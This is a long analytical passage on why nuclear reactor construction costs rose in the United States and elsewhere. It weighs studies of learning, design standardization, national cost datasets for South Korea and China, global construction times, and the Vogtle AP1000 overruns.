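The 30% has a different limitation, because it applies only to the increase in one building's direct cost. Suppose this cost had doubled by 1987, when it was about 3.5% of the plant's total. The increase would equal 1.75% of plant cost, and safety interference, at 30% of that increase, would account for about half a percent of plant cost. Half a percent would be a badly misleading estimate of what regulation cost, since it ignores the rest of the plant and all the indirect costs.

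Better accounts would help, but they might still not give a single percentage for each cause, because the effects multiply. Suppose that changing rules add 20% to the hours a job takes and poor management adds 50%, so that together they add 80% (1.2 × 1.5 = 1.8). Stable rules alone would save 30 points of that, and good management alone would save 60. These savings add up to more than the whole increase because rule changes add more hours when management is poor. The saving from stable rules therefore depends on how well the builders manage the work.

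## Did building each plant differently prevent learning?

American utilities that ordered the same reactor could still build very different plants, because the architect-engineer and the utility's own requirements determined much of the rest of the plant. The four main vendors and roughly 20 architect-engineers could be paired in about 80 ways, and the country built little more than 100 reactors.

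The firms' roles also changed from project to project. Under the early "turnkey" contracts, the vendor delivered a whole plant at a fixed price and absorbed any overrun. According to the American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear Plant Costs*, utilities followed no standard arrangement once they began ordering plants without such contracts. The architect-engineer supervised the constructor on some projects, and the utility did on others. Some utilities hired no general contractor and signed separate contracts with many firms. Duke Power and the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federally owned utility, designed and built their own plants. When a project went badly, the owner sometimes reassigned the work partway through and lost more time while the new firms learned the job.

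Vendors kept changing the reactors too. In *Global Divergence in Nuclear Power Plant Construction*, Benson traces General Electric's boiling water reactors from the BWR-1, a label later given to a mixed group of early designs. Work on the first BWR-3 began several years before any BWR-2 entered commercial operation. Builders combined the BWR-4 and BWR-5 with two different containment designs. General Electric tried to standardize the BWR-6. It always had the same type of containment, and the company asked the regulator to approve a standard safety analysis for it. But the reactor vessel came in three sizes, and each needed its own analysis.

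### Measuring who learned from whom

If customization prevented learning, costs should have fallen where the same firm built the same design again. Berthélemy and Escobar Rangel (2013), in *Nuclear reactors’ construction costs*, tested this on 99 American reactors and 58 French ones, leaving out the early turnkey plants. They treated the French reactors as 29 pairs, for a total of 128 observations. They sorted the American reactors into 14 models, by vendor, cooling system and containment, and the French ones into six.

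For each reactor, they counted the reactors that builders had already completed and divided them into four groups, according to whether the architect-engineer and the model were the same. They also measured how varied the reactors under construction were:

$$H = \sum_m s_m^2$$

Here *s* is each model's share of the reactors under construction in the country. *H* is 1 if all the reactors are the same model and 0.2 if five models have equal shares. The American average was 0.15, equivalent to six or seven equally common models. The French average was 0.47, equivalent to about two.

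Cost and lead time are hard to separate, partly because a utility may pay extra to finish sooner. Berthélemy and Escobar Rangel therefore estimated two equations together. In simplified form:

$$\ln C = \alpha \ln T + \beta \ln E + \dots$$

$$\ln T = \gamma \ln D + \delta \ln E + \dots$$

*C* is overnight cost per kilowatt, *T* is lead time, *E* is experience and *D* is expected growth in electricity demand. The dots stand for the reactor's size, the variety of models under construction, nuclear accidents and other influences. Experience can change cost directly, by β, or through lead time, by α times δ.

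The researchers used expected demand to isolate the effect of lead time on cost. A utility that expects demand to grow quickly has a reason to finish sooner, but the forecast shouldn't otherwise affect what the plant costs. That assumption is doubtful in a boom, when the same forecasts lead many utilities to order plants, which pushes up suppliers' prices. The researchers partly accounted for this by controlling for the number of reactors under construction.

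The table converts their main estimates into the change for each doubling of experience. Only the figures in bold are statistically significant.

| Reactors already completed | Direct change in cost | Change in lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Same architect-engineer, same model | **−9%** | +1% |
| Same architect-engineer, other models | +2% | **+2%** |
| Other architect-engineers, same model | +3% | +1% |
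| Other architect-engineers, other models | −5% | **+10%** |

Costs fell only when the same architect-engineer repeated the same model. The direct effect of this experience on cost was −0.142. Adding the small effect through lead time (1.933 × 0.009) gives a total of −0.125, so cost fell by about 0.125% for each 1% of extra experience. Berthélemy and Escobar Rangel describe this as a 12.4% saving on the second unit, but doubling experience at that rate saves only about 8% (2^−0.125 ≈ 0.917). Benson converts their findings to a learning rate of 10%, which is closer to the saving implied by the direct effect alone.

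The two researchers also tried a formula in which most of the learning comes early. Its estimates imply a saving of about 14% on the second unit and at most 26% on later units, however many are built. It fits the data about as well, and it matches the French pattern of one clear drop after the first plant of a new design.

### How much weight the estimate can bear

As in Escobar Rangel's earlier French study, part of the saving may come from facilities shared by reactors on the same site rather than from learning. The Energy Information Administration reports that in Komanoff's sample of 46 American plants, a duplicate unit on the same site cost about 10% less. That saving is as large as the whole estimated learning effect.

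The 10% increase in lead time in the last row of the table is also hard to attribute to customization. Berthélemy and Escobar Rangel suggest that knowledge gained on one kind of reactor doesn't transfer to another. If that were the only problem, experience with other kinds would leave lead times unchanged instead of increasing them. The count of other firms' reactors of other kinds mostly measures how large the industry had become. Like the national capacity measure Komanoff used, it would therefore reflect anything that slowed construction as the industry grew.

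Variety among the reactors under construction also seems to have lengthened lead times and raised costs. Reducing variety from the American average to the French average would shorten lead time by about 17%. That would cut cost by about 30% in the main version of the model, but by only 18% in a version that also includes patents. The researchers suggest that a varied set of reactors strains suppliers and gives the regulator more designs to assess.

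They found a similar effect on lead time when they added Canada, Britain, Japan and South Korea. The estimate comes from changes within each country over time, and the effect doesn't appear in a simple comparison of countries. Britain had the most uniform reactors of the six countries, with an average index of 0.86, but took 8.6 years to build one, while Japan, with an index of 0.34, took 4.1 years. Csereklyei and colleagues, whose study of construction times found no effect from Three Mile Island, did find that builders finished some standardized designs faster, but not all, according to Benson.

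Taken at face value, these estimates put a rough upper limit on how much customization added to costs. If one architect-engineer had built all 99 American reactors to one model, learning would have made the last one about 44% cheaper than the first, other things being equal. Reducing variety to the French level would save up to another 30%. Together these would cut the cost of the last reactor by about 60%, so a sevenfold rise in cost would have been almost threefold. This estimate is generous because it assumes every reactor was finished in time for the next builder to learn from it, which was far from true.

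The model also estimates that, after allowing for longer construction, a reactor of twice the capacity cost about 31% less per kilowatt. The Energy Information Administration's estimate and Escobar Rangel's earlier work on France both suggested instead that larger reactors cost more per kilowatt. Estimates of the effect of size seem to depend heavily on what else a model includes.

### Does it matter who manages the work?

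Earlier studies suggest that an architect-engineer could learn even while switching between models. Komanoff estimated that cost fell 7% each time a firm doubled its experience, which, the Energy Information Administration explains, included every plant the firm had engineered. Construction time fell by about the same percentage. Mooz's second study found that each doubling of a firm's experience saved about $67 per kilowatt, in 1978 dollars, but found no sign that firms learned from the rest of the industry.

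Berthélemy and Escobar Rangel used the same broad measure and found no significant effect on cost. Their data continue into the 1990s, whereas Komanoff's stop in 1978. Architect-engineers may have learned in the early years, and later changes may have made their experience less useful, but neither study tested this.

The owner's role also seems to have affected cost, although studies disagree about which role helped. Forsyth and colleagues review several of these studies, including one by Jansma and Borcherding, in *Analysis of Stakeholder Involvement in Nuclear Power Plant Cost Overruns*.

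| Study | Role the owner took on | Cost compared with other plants |
|---|---|---|
| Energy Information Administration | Managing construction | About 35% lower |
| Jansma and Borcherding | Managing construction | Lower |
| Jansma and Borcherding | Architect-engineer | Higher |
| Komanoff | Designing and building the plant | Higher |
| Berthélemy and Escobar Rangel | Architect-engineer | About 21% lower |

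The evidence is more consistent for owners managing construction than for owners designing the plant. The Energy Information Administration's sample of 67 reactors included 18 whose owners managed construction, while Komanoff's included only six that their owners had designed and built. An owner who manages construction can see what the work costs without relying on a contractor's account, and keeps any savings that come from experience.

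But utilities with a long record of building their own power stations were more likely to manage their own reactor projects, and they might have controlled costs well under any arrangement. A utility that took over construction might therefore save less than 35%. Duke built its own plants, and its Catawba 2, which opened in 1986, cost about €2,000 per kilowatt in 2010 euros. Hope Creek in New Jersey opened the same year and cost about €6,250 per kilowatt. TVA also built its own plants, yet its Watts Bar 1 took 23 years.

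### Were the standard designs really standard?

Costs rose within all four American designs with more than 8 gigawatts installed, but Eash-Gates and colleagues warn that these plants were standard only in name. Berthélemy and Escobar Rangel's list includes 31 American reactors with Westinghouse's four-loop design, in three kinds of containment. One kind uses large stores of ice to condense steam after an accident, so its building is very different. Different architect-engineers also laid out the pipes, cables and supports, which account for much of the site work. In Berthélemy and Escobar Rangel's six-country data, the average American reactor came after only two others of the same model by the same architect-engineer, compared with nine in France.

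Rising requirements could also have hidden learning within a design. Suppose one firm builds 16 plants of a single design over eight years. Repetition cuts the cost per plant by 8% with each doubling of the number built, while new requirements and other changes add 9% a year. The sixteenth plant then costs 43% more than the first. So the rise in cost within each design shows only that any saving from repetition was too small to offset whatever was pushing costs up.

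A long series of true duplicates would be a better test, but the United States never built one. The American Nuclear Society names two programmes that aimed to do so. Duke cancelled one of them, Project 81. In the other, SNUPPS, several utilities ordered the same plant, but they finished only two, Callaway in Missouri and Wolf Creek in Kansas.

### Could changing rules have forced customization?

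A vendor can't sell an exact copy of a 1970 plant in 1975 if the regulator no longer accepts the 1970 design. Berthélemy and Escobar Rangel cite Cooper's argument that the rapid growth of American safety guidance limited standardization in this way. If so, unstable rules caused part of the cost of customization. Customization also slowed licensing, because a regulator faced with many designs takes longer to review each one.

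Changing rules can't account for all the variety, though. General Electric had already replaced the BWR-2 with a later design before the Atomic Energy Commission published its first regulatory guide in 1970. New rules also can't explain why two utilities that ordered the same reactor at the same time ended up with different plants. Those differences came from having many owners and architect-engineers.

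The American Nuclear Society cites a study by Theodore Barry from the early 1970s, which attributed only about 12% of change notices during construction to regulatory requirements and many of the others to poor coordination between subcontractors and trades. This figure may understate the regulator's part, because it counts notices and not their cost, and one change can lead to many more. The study also predates the busiest years of rule-making. Still, it suggests that stable rules alone would not have given builders a settled design.

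Glenn Williams, an engineer who worked for two architect-engineering firms, told the society about a two-unit project with fixed-price contracts. Hundreds of change requests were pending in a typical month, and each one the owners approved tended to create others. Contractors charged heavily for the changes, and the owners eventually paid hundreds of millions of dollars to get out of the contracts.

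### Why variety did not stop turbines and solar panels

Benson makes the more general objection that variety alone doesn't prevent learning. Gas turbines and solar panels became much cheaper even though many competing firms make them, keep their innovations to themselves and regularly bring out new models.

As with General Electric's turbines, high sales make up for the variety. If 20 firms each make a million panels, they all get plenty of practice. The 99 American reactors in Berthélemy and Escobar Rangel's sample averaged only seven per model, and the average would be lower if it counted differences between architect-engineers. Learning depends on how many copies of each design are built, so customization does more harm to products that come in large units and sell in small numbers.

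Factories can also keep much of their process the same when the product changes. Jessika Trancik, one of Eash-Gates's co-authors, told MIT News that standardized manufacturing is part of the reason solar panels and lithium-ion batteries became about 95% cheaper. A panel maker can introduce a new cell and keep most of its machines and staff, whereas a new reactor layout changes the sequence of work for thousands of people on a site that may never have another reactor.

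### What standardization gives up

Repeating one design also means forgoing improvements to it. In David and Rothwell's framing, as Benson describes it, a firm that builds identical plants can learn only to build them more efficiently. A firm that makes every plant different can discover better designs, but it has to pay to develop each one, and its workers have to keep adjusting. Freezing the BWR-2 design, for example, would have prevented General Electric from improving it by cutting the number of recirculation loops. The best balance depends on how good the current design is, which nobody knows early on.

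New nuclear designs generally seem to have cost more. Berthélemy and Escobar Rangel measured innovation by each country's stock of nuclear patents, giving older patents less weight. A 10% larger stock was associated with costs about 14% higher. They attribute this to innovation aimed mainly at safety, which produced safer but more complex reactors. However, the patent stock has only one value per country each year, so it could also reflect other national trends. The result is also weak evidence about radically different reactors, because the patents mostly covered gradual changes to designs from the 1950s.

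French engineering costs indicate more directly what a new design can cost. EDF gave the two researchers figures for engineering and related expenses that the Cour des comptes had published only as totals. Including these expenses raises the cost of Tricastin 3 and 4, which repeated an existing design, from €822 to about €920 per kilowatt. At Chooz, the first plant of the all-French N4 series, the cost rises from €1,635 to about €2,200. The added expenses per kilowatt were nearly six times as high at Chooz, although its long delay before opening probably accounts for some of the difference. EDF could spread the N4 design cost over only the four reactors it built.

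Reactors that share a design can also share a flaw. Suppose a country has 50 reactors, and each design has a 10% chance of a hidden fault that would force every reactor using it to close for six months. An average of five reactors would close whether the country had one design or ten. But the chance of all 50 closing at once would be 10% with one design, and one in ten billion with ten designs whose faults are independent.

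A fault shared by standardized plants matters most to a country that depends heavily on nuclear power, as France did by 2000, when reactors supplied 75% of its electricity. In December 2021 EDF found cracks in safety pipes at Civaux 1 and also closed the other three reactors of the same N4 design. Standardization still helps with repairs, because engineers can design one repair and use it at every plant, but the owner may have to do without all those plants until it is ready.

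## Have other countries avoided the rise?

South Korea and China both report that their reactors became cheaper in real terms as they built more of them. If the figures are right, negative learning is not inherent to nuclear power. But nobody outside the two countries has audited the figures, and much of the debate is about how far to trust them.

### Costs in seven countries

Jessica Lovering, Arthur Yip and Ted Nordhaus published the seven-country dataset in 2016, partly because most earlier research covered only the United States and France. According to their *Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power*, two of the main studies of those countries covered 157 reactors, 26% of all those completed. The new dataset gave overnight costs for 349 reactors, 58% of the world total, and added Canada, West Germany, Japan, India and South Korea. It also went back to the small American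 reactors of the 1950s.

According to the Breakthrough Institute, the pro-nuclear research group where Lovering and Nordhaus worked, the United States was an outlier. Costs rose much less steeply in many other countries and fell in some periods. In South Korea they fell almost continuously, and the latest reactor cost about half as much as the first, begun in 1971. The three researchers concluded that "there is no inherent cost escalation trend associated with nuclear technology".

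*Nuclear power learning and deployment rates* (Lang, 2017) used the same data to calculate learning rates for each country. Costs had first fallen and then risen almost everywhere, so Lang fitted a separate line to each period. He placed the turning point for the United States at 32 gigawatts of reactors begun worldwide, for Canada and Europe at 64, and for Asia at 100. The rates below are for each doubling of a country's own capacity.

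| Country | Learning rate before the turning point | Learning rate after it |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 24% | −102% |
| West Germany | 16% | −62% |
| Japan | 23% | −35% |
| Canada | 19% | −20% |
| France | 28% | −10% |
| India | 2% | −8% |
| South Korea | no reactors yet | 12% |

The Korean rate fits the reported halving of cost. Going from one reactor to 28 takes almost five doublings, and a 12% reduction with each doubling would cut cost by about 46%.

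The other rates are harder to reconcile with Nordhaus's summary for the Breakthrough Institute, which describes costs in Japan, India and South Korea as stable or falling. Lang's line for Japan rises by 35% per doubling. The two may cover different years. Lang's second period for Japan starts in the early 1970s, while Nordhaus emphasizes that costs worldwide have been fairly stable since the mid-1980s, so Japanese costs may have risen first and levelled off later.

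Lang finds that India's costs rose by only 8% with each doubling of Indian capacity, but by 54% with each doubling of world capacity. The first figure is lower because India's programme started from almost nothing and doubled more often than world capacity, which doubled little more than twice over the period. The same rise in cost is therefore spread over more doublings.

### Which objections change the result?

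Two groups of critics responded in the same journal. Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016), whose work on American and French costs had been called too narrow in the new paper, wrote *A reply to “Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors”*. Gilbert and colleagues, who had studied cost overruns, also responded. Lovering, Nordhaus and Yip answered both groups.

Both groups objected to the use of overnight cost, which excludes interest and so hides much of what a buyer pays. Interest made up 46% of the upfront cost of an average American reactor, a figure Gilbert and colleagues took from the 2016 paper itself. Lovering, Nordhaus and Yip (2017) replied in *Apples and oranges* that economic conditions and financing arrangements vary so much between countries and decades that they would obscure any trend in construction costs.

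Each side is right about a different question. A utility deciding whether to order a reactor needs the total cost, including interest. A researcher asking whether construction itself became more expensive needs a figure that changes in interest rates don't affect. Including interest alters the trend only if interest rates or lead times change. American and French construction times grew longer, so including interest makes those increases steeper. It probably does not reverse the Korean fall, because construction times in South Korea stayed fairly short and stable. Interest would add a similar percentage to the cost of the first reactor and the last, unless interest rates had risen enormously.

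The early American reactors matter more. Koomey and colleagues object that the demonstration plants of the 1950s and early 1960s produced at most a couple of hundred megawatts, and many only tens. A plant that small is expensive per kilowatt however well it is built, so costs could have fallen simply because the next plants were bigger. American costs also fell among the turnkey plants ordered between 1964 and 1967, but those plants were sold at fixed prices, which may not reflect what they cost to build.

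Nordhaus's claim that American costs fell for more than a decade before they rose depends mostly on these plants. Lang's paper depends on them even more. He extends the early trend to 2015 and estimates that nuclear power could have cost about a tenth of what it does, which assumes that savings from the first, tiny reactors would have continued for another 45 years.

Koomey and colleagues object that the French audit figures omit engineering and pre-operation expenses from each reactor's cost, and that the auditors reduced EDF's own figure for interest from €23 billion to €13 billion. Lovering and colleagues therefore worked from a total of €73 billion, when the full overnight cost was €83 billion and the cost with EDF's interest was €106 billion. This makes French reactors look too cheap and may understate the French rise somewhat, but it does not affect the figures for the other six countries.

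Koomey and colleagues read the graphs as showing that costs fell in the modern era in only one of the seven countries, South Korea. The national utility supplied the Korean figures privately, and no independent body checked them. Gilbert and colleagues noticed that different parts of the 2016 paper give different numbers of Korean reactors, from 24 to 28, although the country had only 24 in 2014. They suspect that some of the costs are the utility's estimates for unfinished plants.

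If so, the end of the Korean trend is its least reliable part, since reactors usually cost more than their owners expect. Suppose the first reactor cost 100 and the utility expected the latest to cost 50. An overrun of 65%, the median in Gilbert and colleagues' own international sample, would raise the latest to about 83. The fall would shrink from 50% to 17%, and it would take an overrun of 100% to cancel it.

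Koomey and colleagues also complained that they couldn't check the calculations because the dataset was not public. The Breakthrough Institute now offers it for download, and Lang has re-analysed it. Other researchers can therefore check the arithmetic, but they still can't independently verify the Korean costs, which the utility reported.

Even if the Korean figures are accurate, costs fell from a high starting point. According to Gilbert and colleagues, recent Korean reactors cost around $2,000 per kilowatt, while most reactors begun around the world in the 1970s had cost between $1,000 and $2,000. South Korea skipped the demonstration stage and began by importing large reactors. Its costs may have fallen partly because Korean firms took over work that the country had been buying abroad. The countries selling the reactors could not save money this way.

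The Korean programme also had several features that could lower costs. One utility owns, designs, builds and runs all the plants. According to the Breakthrough Institute's *Apples to Apples to Atoms*, the utility usually built reactors in pairs, often with four to eight on a site, so later reactors could use the same roads, workshops and experienced crews as earlier ones.

The two sides agree more than their tone suggests. Koomey and colleagues write that there is no single cost trend for all reactors, and at best one for each country, shaped by its institutions and technology. They quote a passage from the 2016 paper that makes much the same point. The two sides still disagree about what counts as normal. Costs rose after 1970 in six of the seven countries, as the critics stress, but ten times as fast per doubling in the United States as in France.

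### How China kept its costs level

China has expanded its nuclear fleet far more than any other country in the past two decades, and had 58 operating reactors in 2024. Liu, He and colleagues (2025) collected construction costs for these plants in *Can China break the 'cost curse' of nuclear power?* and found that overnight cost per kilowatt had halved by the early 2000s and then stayed roughly level. Most reactors took five to six years to build.

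Shangwei Liu put current costs at $1,800 to $2,500 per kilowatt in a Belfer Center talk, *Breaking the Cost Escalation Curse on Nuclear Power*. The Breakthrough Institute's *Not Dead Yet* gives a similar, older estimate of about $2,300 per kilowatt for the reactors that China and South Korea completed in 2015, or about $3,100 with financing.

Liu and colleagues think the main reason for the fall was that China learned to make the parts itself, in three stages:

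1. From the 1990s to 2005, China imported foreign reactors. Chinese firms did the civil engineering and made the simpler components, while researchers began to develop a Chinese reactor from a French design.
2. Between 2005 and 2010, Chinese manufacturers moved on to complex parts that affect safety, including reactor cores. The country began building about 30 reactors of two domestic types.
3. After the Fukushima accident in Japan in 2011, the government wanted safer plants. China worked with American and French companies on newer designs and developed advanced models of its own.

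Some Chinese components, such as tubes, ring cranes and charging pumps, cost half as much as imported ones. The researchers also found that plants with more domestic content, the share of a plant's contracts by value that went to Chinese firms, had lower overnight costs. The relationship was nearly linear.

Replacing imports would explain why costs fell and then stopped falling. Suppose a plant costs $100 with every part imported, and China can make any part for half the price. The plant costs $90 when China makes a fifth of the parts, $60 when it makes four-fifths, and $50 when it makes all of them, after which there are no imports left to replace. The experience curve would show a positive learning rate while costs were falling, even if no factory or crew had improved with practice.

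The correlation doesn't show how much of the saving came from domestic production. Domestic content rose over the same years in which Chinese firms gained experience and began building more reactors at each site. Plants with low domestic content also tended to be China's first of an unfamiliar foreign design, and the first plant of a new design is usually expensive wherever its parts come from. The companies calculate domestic content themselves and publish it as an achievement, so they have a reason to overstate it. A contract with a Chinese firm may also include parts the firm bought abroad.

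The cost figures also have limits. Liu had no audited accounts and gathered the figures from news reports, industry publications, statistical yearbooks, interviews and the environmental assessments that owners file before construction and operation. He tried to use final costs rather than budgets, and he assumed that reactors built together at one plant had cost the same per kilowatt.

Most of his sources gave total investment, so he removed the interest by assuming a rate of 3.5%, which is typical of what the state-owned companies pay. If spending is even over six years, interest adds about 9% to the overnight cost at 3.5% and about 13% at 5%, so assuming 3.5% when the true rate was 5% would shift the estimate by only about 4%.

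State ownership could cause a larger error. If a state-owned supplier sells equipment to a state-owned power company below cost, the loss appears in the supplier's accounts instead of in the cost of the plant. Reported plant costs could therefore be too low, but this would hide a rising trend only if the unrecorded support had kept growing.

Liu also looked for signs that practice had lowered costs, and found few. One of the two domestic reactor types showed no statistically significant learning. Costs did fall within the other type, the CPR, but its builders were also using more Chinese parts and building four or six reactors at once instead of two.

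Liu could test for learning more precisely with construction schedules, because outsiders can verify them. Firms that put up the buildings became faster with experience, but firms that installed the equipment became slower, perhaps because the equipment differed between models and became more complicated. The second reactor of a pair took as long to build as the first. Liu thinks learning by doing explains very little of the Chinese record, including the part that looks like a success.

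### Construction times around the world

Benson's *Global Divergence in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* uses lead times instead of costs, because every source of cost data is open to dispute. The International Atomic Energy Agency records the dates needed to calculate them, so his data cover nearly every commercial reactor in the world. He also obtained technical details that earlier studies lacked, such as operating temperature, the number of cooling loops and the type of containment.

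He first estimated how these features affected lead time among reactors in the same country, allowing for the year construction began. A one-gigawatt reactor takes about 69% longer to build than a hypothetical 50-megawatt one would, or 86 months instead of 51. Reactors with standard designs took about 10% less time than custom-built ones. Plants that could discharge their waste heat directly into a river or the sea took about 13% less time than those that needed cooling towers or similar equipment.

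Benson then used the features he had measured, including reactor size, to predict how long each reactor would have taken in an average country and an average year. The predictions explain about 30% of the variation in actual lead times, and they do not rise noticeably over the decades. Changes in those features therefore can't be the only reason construction came to take longer in Western countries. Benson had little information on safety equipment, so more demanding safety systems may account for some of the increase.

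Worldwide, a reactor with a predicted lead time 10% longer than another's usually took about 10% longer to build. In East Asia, where builders generally finished sooner than predicted, the difference was smaller, so size and complexity added less time to construction.

Benson thought politics might explain such differences between countries. The people who live near a reactor bear most of the risk, while customers hundreds of kilometres away benefit from the electricity. He expected regional and local governments to obstruct construction more where they had the power to do so. Even in centralized South Korea, a county government delayed new reactors at Yonggwang in the 1990s by cancelling their construction permits.

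His first results supported the idea. Among reactors with similar recorded features, those in countries with federal constitutions took about 23% longer to build than those in centralized states. A one-standard-deviation increase in a continuous measure of regional power was associated with a lead time about 9.5% longer, or eight months for a typical one-gigawatt reactor.

The link disappeared when Benson compared only reactors of the same model. There are two possible explanations, and his data can't show which is right. Decentralized countries may build different reactors, with time-consuming features that his data don't include. Or the comparison may be too weak to detect anything, because most models exist in only one country or a few similar ones.

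India's record counts against the theory. India is a federal country that developed its heavy-water reactors with little foreign help, after its nuclear weapons programme cut it off from most suppliers. Yet its lead times for these reactors fell clearly as it built more of them. In the average country, by contrast, builders did not become faster by repeating reactors of the same family.

Japan took an average of only 4.7 years to build a reactor, and the time fell slightly between the 1970s and the 1990s. But this counts only the time after the first concrete was poured, so it leaves out earlier disputes. Benson cites research showing that nearly half of Japan's attempts to site reactors failed. The government paid communities to accept plants, and utilities often withdrew when opposition persisted, so these disputes were settled before construction began.

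Fast construction didn't guarantee stable costs either. According to Lang's figures, Japanese reactors became considerably more expensive while Japan was building them faster than almost any other country.

### What the successful countries had in common

If either the Korean or the Chinese figures are even roughly right, costs do not have to rise as a country builds more reactors. Both countries would have to have concealed large increases for this to be wrong. Their short construction times make it unlikely that either hid an increase like the American one, because the rework and idle crews that made American plants so expensive also delayed them. Building quickly doesn't guarantee low costs, however, as Japan shows.

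China's record also shows that large reactors don't always become more expensive to build. Most of its reactors produce about one gigawatt, and their costs stayed level. Liu found no relationship between size and cost among them, but so many are of similar size that he could hardly have detected one. Tougher safety standards did not start a lasting rise in China either. The first reactors built to post-Fukushima designs were slow and expensive to build, but Liu puts the cost of the main Chinese model at about $2,000 per kilowatt, within the range of the rest of the fleet.

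It is much harder to say which policies kept costs down. Pielke lists five reasons why costs rose in some countries and not in others, and puts rule changes during construction first. The OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency (2020) credits suitable governing frameworks, and points to past programmes in France, Japan and South Korea. Liu and colleagues emphasize domestic supply chains. The two success stories, South Korea and China, fit all these accounts because both had stable rules, repeated designs, steady orders, state-owned buyers and cheap labour at the same time. Since the two countries had nearly the same combination, we can't tell from them which parts of it were necessary.

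France helps narrow the explanation a little. It had one state-owned buyer, stable rules and long series of similar reactors, but its costs still rose by about two-thirds, so those conditions were not enough to prevent a rise, though they may be necessary. France had higher wages than the two Asian countries and, unlike them, was running short of orders by the 1980s. It also had a strong nuclear industry from the start, so it had fewer expensive imports to replace.

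Cheap labour can explain why Chinese reactors cost less than American ones, but not why their cost stayed level. Chinese wages have risen several-fold since 2000, which should have made each plant more expensive. Something must have offset the higher wages, perhaps cheaper components, better management or fewer hours of work per plant.

A better test is to compare the cost of one design in two countries. China has exported its main advanced reactor to Pakistan, where, according to Liu, it cost about twice as much per kilowatt as at home. This is strong evidence that a reactor's cost depends on more than its design. But the builders in Pakistan also had a different regulator, different workers, few local suppliers and only a handful of orders, and this comparison cannot separate the effects of those differences.

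## What did Western reactors begun since 2005 show?

When American and European utilities began ordering reactors again in the 2000s, they adopted several of the remedies that the three explanations suggest. The Vogtle plant in Georgia used a standard design that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had certified in advance, a single licence for construction and operation, and large factory-built sections. Every Western project still went far over budget. Some of the remedies failed, and others were never properly tested.

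### Vogtle's cost and schedule

Vogtle already had two reactors when Georgia Power and three other owners decided to add Units 3 and 4. Each is an AP1000, Westinghouse's 1,100-megawatt design. In 2009 state regulators approved a cost of $6.4 billion, including interest, for Georgia Power's 45.7% share. If the other owners' costs were in proportion, the two new units would have cost about $14 billion.

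Georgia Power had planned to open Vogtle Units 3 and 4 in 2016 and 2017. Unit 3 entered commercial operation at the end of July 2023, according to Reuters Events' *Vogtle’s troubles bring US nuclear challenge into focus*, and Unit 4 followed in April 2024. Carter and Larsen (2025), in *Nuclear Energy Renaissance*, put the overrun at more than $16 billion, and Fortune (2023) at $17 billion, so the total exceeded $30 billion. S&P Global (2024) calls the total difficult to determine, and the owners had different financing costs.

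The table shows Georgia Power's share of the construction cost, excluding interest because that makes the cost easier to follow. It adds back about $1.5 billion that Toshiba, Westinghouse's parent, paid Georgia Power under a guarantee.

| Date of estimate | Georgia Power's share of construction cost | Opening of Unit 3 | Opening of Unit 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | $4.4 billion | 2016 | 2017 |
| 2016 | $5.7 billion | June 2019 | June 2020 |
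| 2017 | $8.8 billion | November 2021 | November 2022 |
| 2018 | $9.9 billion | November 2021 | November 2022 |
| 2023 | $11.7 billion | July 2023 (actual) | April 2024 (actual) |

The final figure is 2.6 times the first. Scaled up to the whole plant, it is about $11,600 per kilowatt, close to Carter and Larsen's $11,000.

The biggest jump came between 2016 and 2017, when the owners discovered the extra cost, which may have arisen earlier. Their contract with Westinghouse was essentially fixed-price, so Westinghouse had to pay for any extra hours and materials. When it went bankrupt in March 2017, the owners saw its detailed estimates and subcontracts for the first time and concluded that its opening dates were unachievable. The table leaves out any losses Westinghouse had already absorbed, so the plant may have cost more to build than its owners paid.

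The cause of the 2018 cost increase is clearer. Georgia Power attributes it to a larger role and fee for the new construction contractor, more supervisors and engineers on site, and incentives to recruit and keep staff. Much of this is indirect cost, which also made up most of the increase in American reactor construction costs between 1976 and 1987.

### A certified design that wasn't finished

Georgia's regulators approved the choice of the AP1000 partly because it was the only new design with a certificate. But the certificate covered the safety design, and builders also need detailed drawings for every pipe, cable and support. According to the Atlanta Journal-Constitution, Georgia Power began construction in 2009 without a completed design. *Analysis of Stakeholder Involvement in Nuclear Power Plant Cost Overruns* describes low design completion as typical of recent Western projects.

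Even the certified part of the design was still changing. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had certified an earlier version in 2006 and did not approve a major amendment until December 2011. The American Nuclear Society's *Root cause of Vogtle and VC Summer delays* argues that, on the day of that approval, anyone could have predicted the delay and extra cost.

The single licence made an unfinished design harder to complete, because the plant had to match the approved design and many changes therefore needed a formal amendment. By August 2023 the regulator had dealt with 195 amendment requests at Vogtle, according to the *10 CFR Part 52 Construction Lessons-Learned Report* (Nist and Lopez-Santiago, 2024). Some were trivial, such as those needed to edit a document's bibliography because the whole document had protected status.

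### Factory-made modules

Fortune lists prefabrication among the promises that didn't work out at Vogtle. Georgia Power blames an immature industry for poor first-time quality, which led to substantial rework. It also says new American suppliers had to learn nuclear standards.

Different groups of firms supplied the structural modules and the reactor's cooling system, and they followed different welding codes and had separate quality-assurance programmes. Nist and Lopez-Santiago therefore warn that inspectors can learn little about one by inspecting the welds on the other.

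The factories were also new to making these modules, so prefabrication moved some of the early mistakes off site without removing them. Vogtle and its sister plant in South Carolina needed only four sets of modules between them, far too few to show what a factory could achieve with a long series. But the experience does show that factory work isn't automatically good or cheap.

Poor records could also force crews to redo finished work. NRIC's *Recent QA Experience from Vogtle* (2024) explains that if a crew moved on without promptly completing its paperwork, others might have to recheck or redo the work. Sometimes they could do neither because later construction had closed off the area. At Unit 3, state monitors criticized the company's oversight after a backlog built up, and the Atlanta Journal-Constitution reports that the company promised to avoid a repeat at Unit 4.

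### Who was to blame for the delays?

By 2012 Georgia Power was in several legal disputes with its construction partners, Westinghouse and Stone & Webster. The contractors argued that actions by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had caused design changes and licensing delays, and that the contract required the owners to pay for these. The owners denied it. The two sides settled at the end of 2015, before any court had decided who was right.

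This is one reason it is hard to divide the overrun between regulation, design and management. If Westinghouse submitted a design late and the regulator then asked for changes, each could blame the other for the delay, and a lot of money would depend on who was at fault.

The contract also seems to have made matters worse. A fixed price protects the customer only while the contractor can afford its losses. After the bankruptcy, the owners took over managing the project and hired Bechtel on a contract that reimbursed its costs and tied part of its fee to cost and schedule. They then had to review hundreds of subcontracts when the plant was half built.

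South Carolina's utilities had ordered two nearly identical reactors for the V.C. Summer plant but abandoned them after the bankruptcy. They had spent $9 billion by then, according to Nucleation Capital, an investment firm. Averages of cost per kilowatt leave these reactors out because they never produced power, so the averages understate what the United States spent trying to build AP1000s. In December 2025 Carter and Larsen reported talks about restarting construction.

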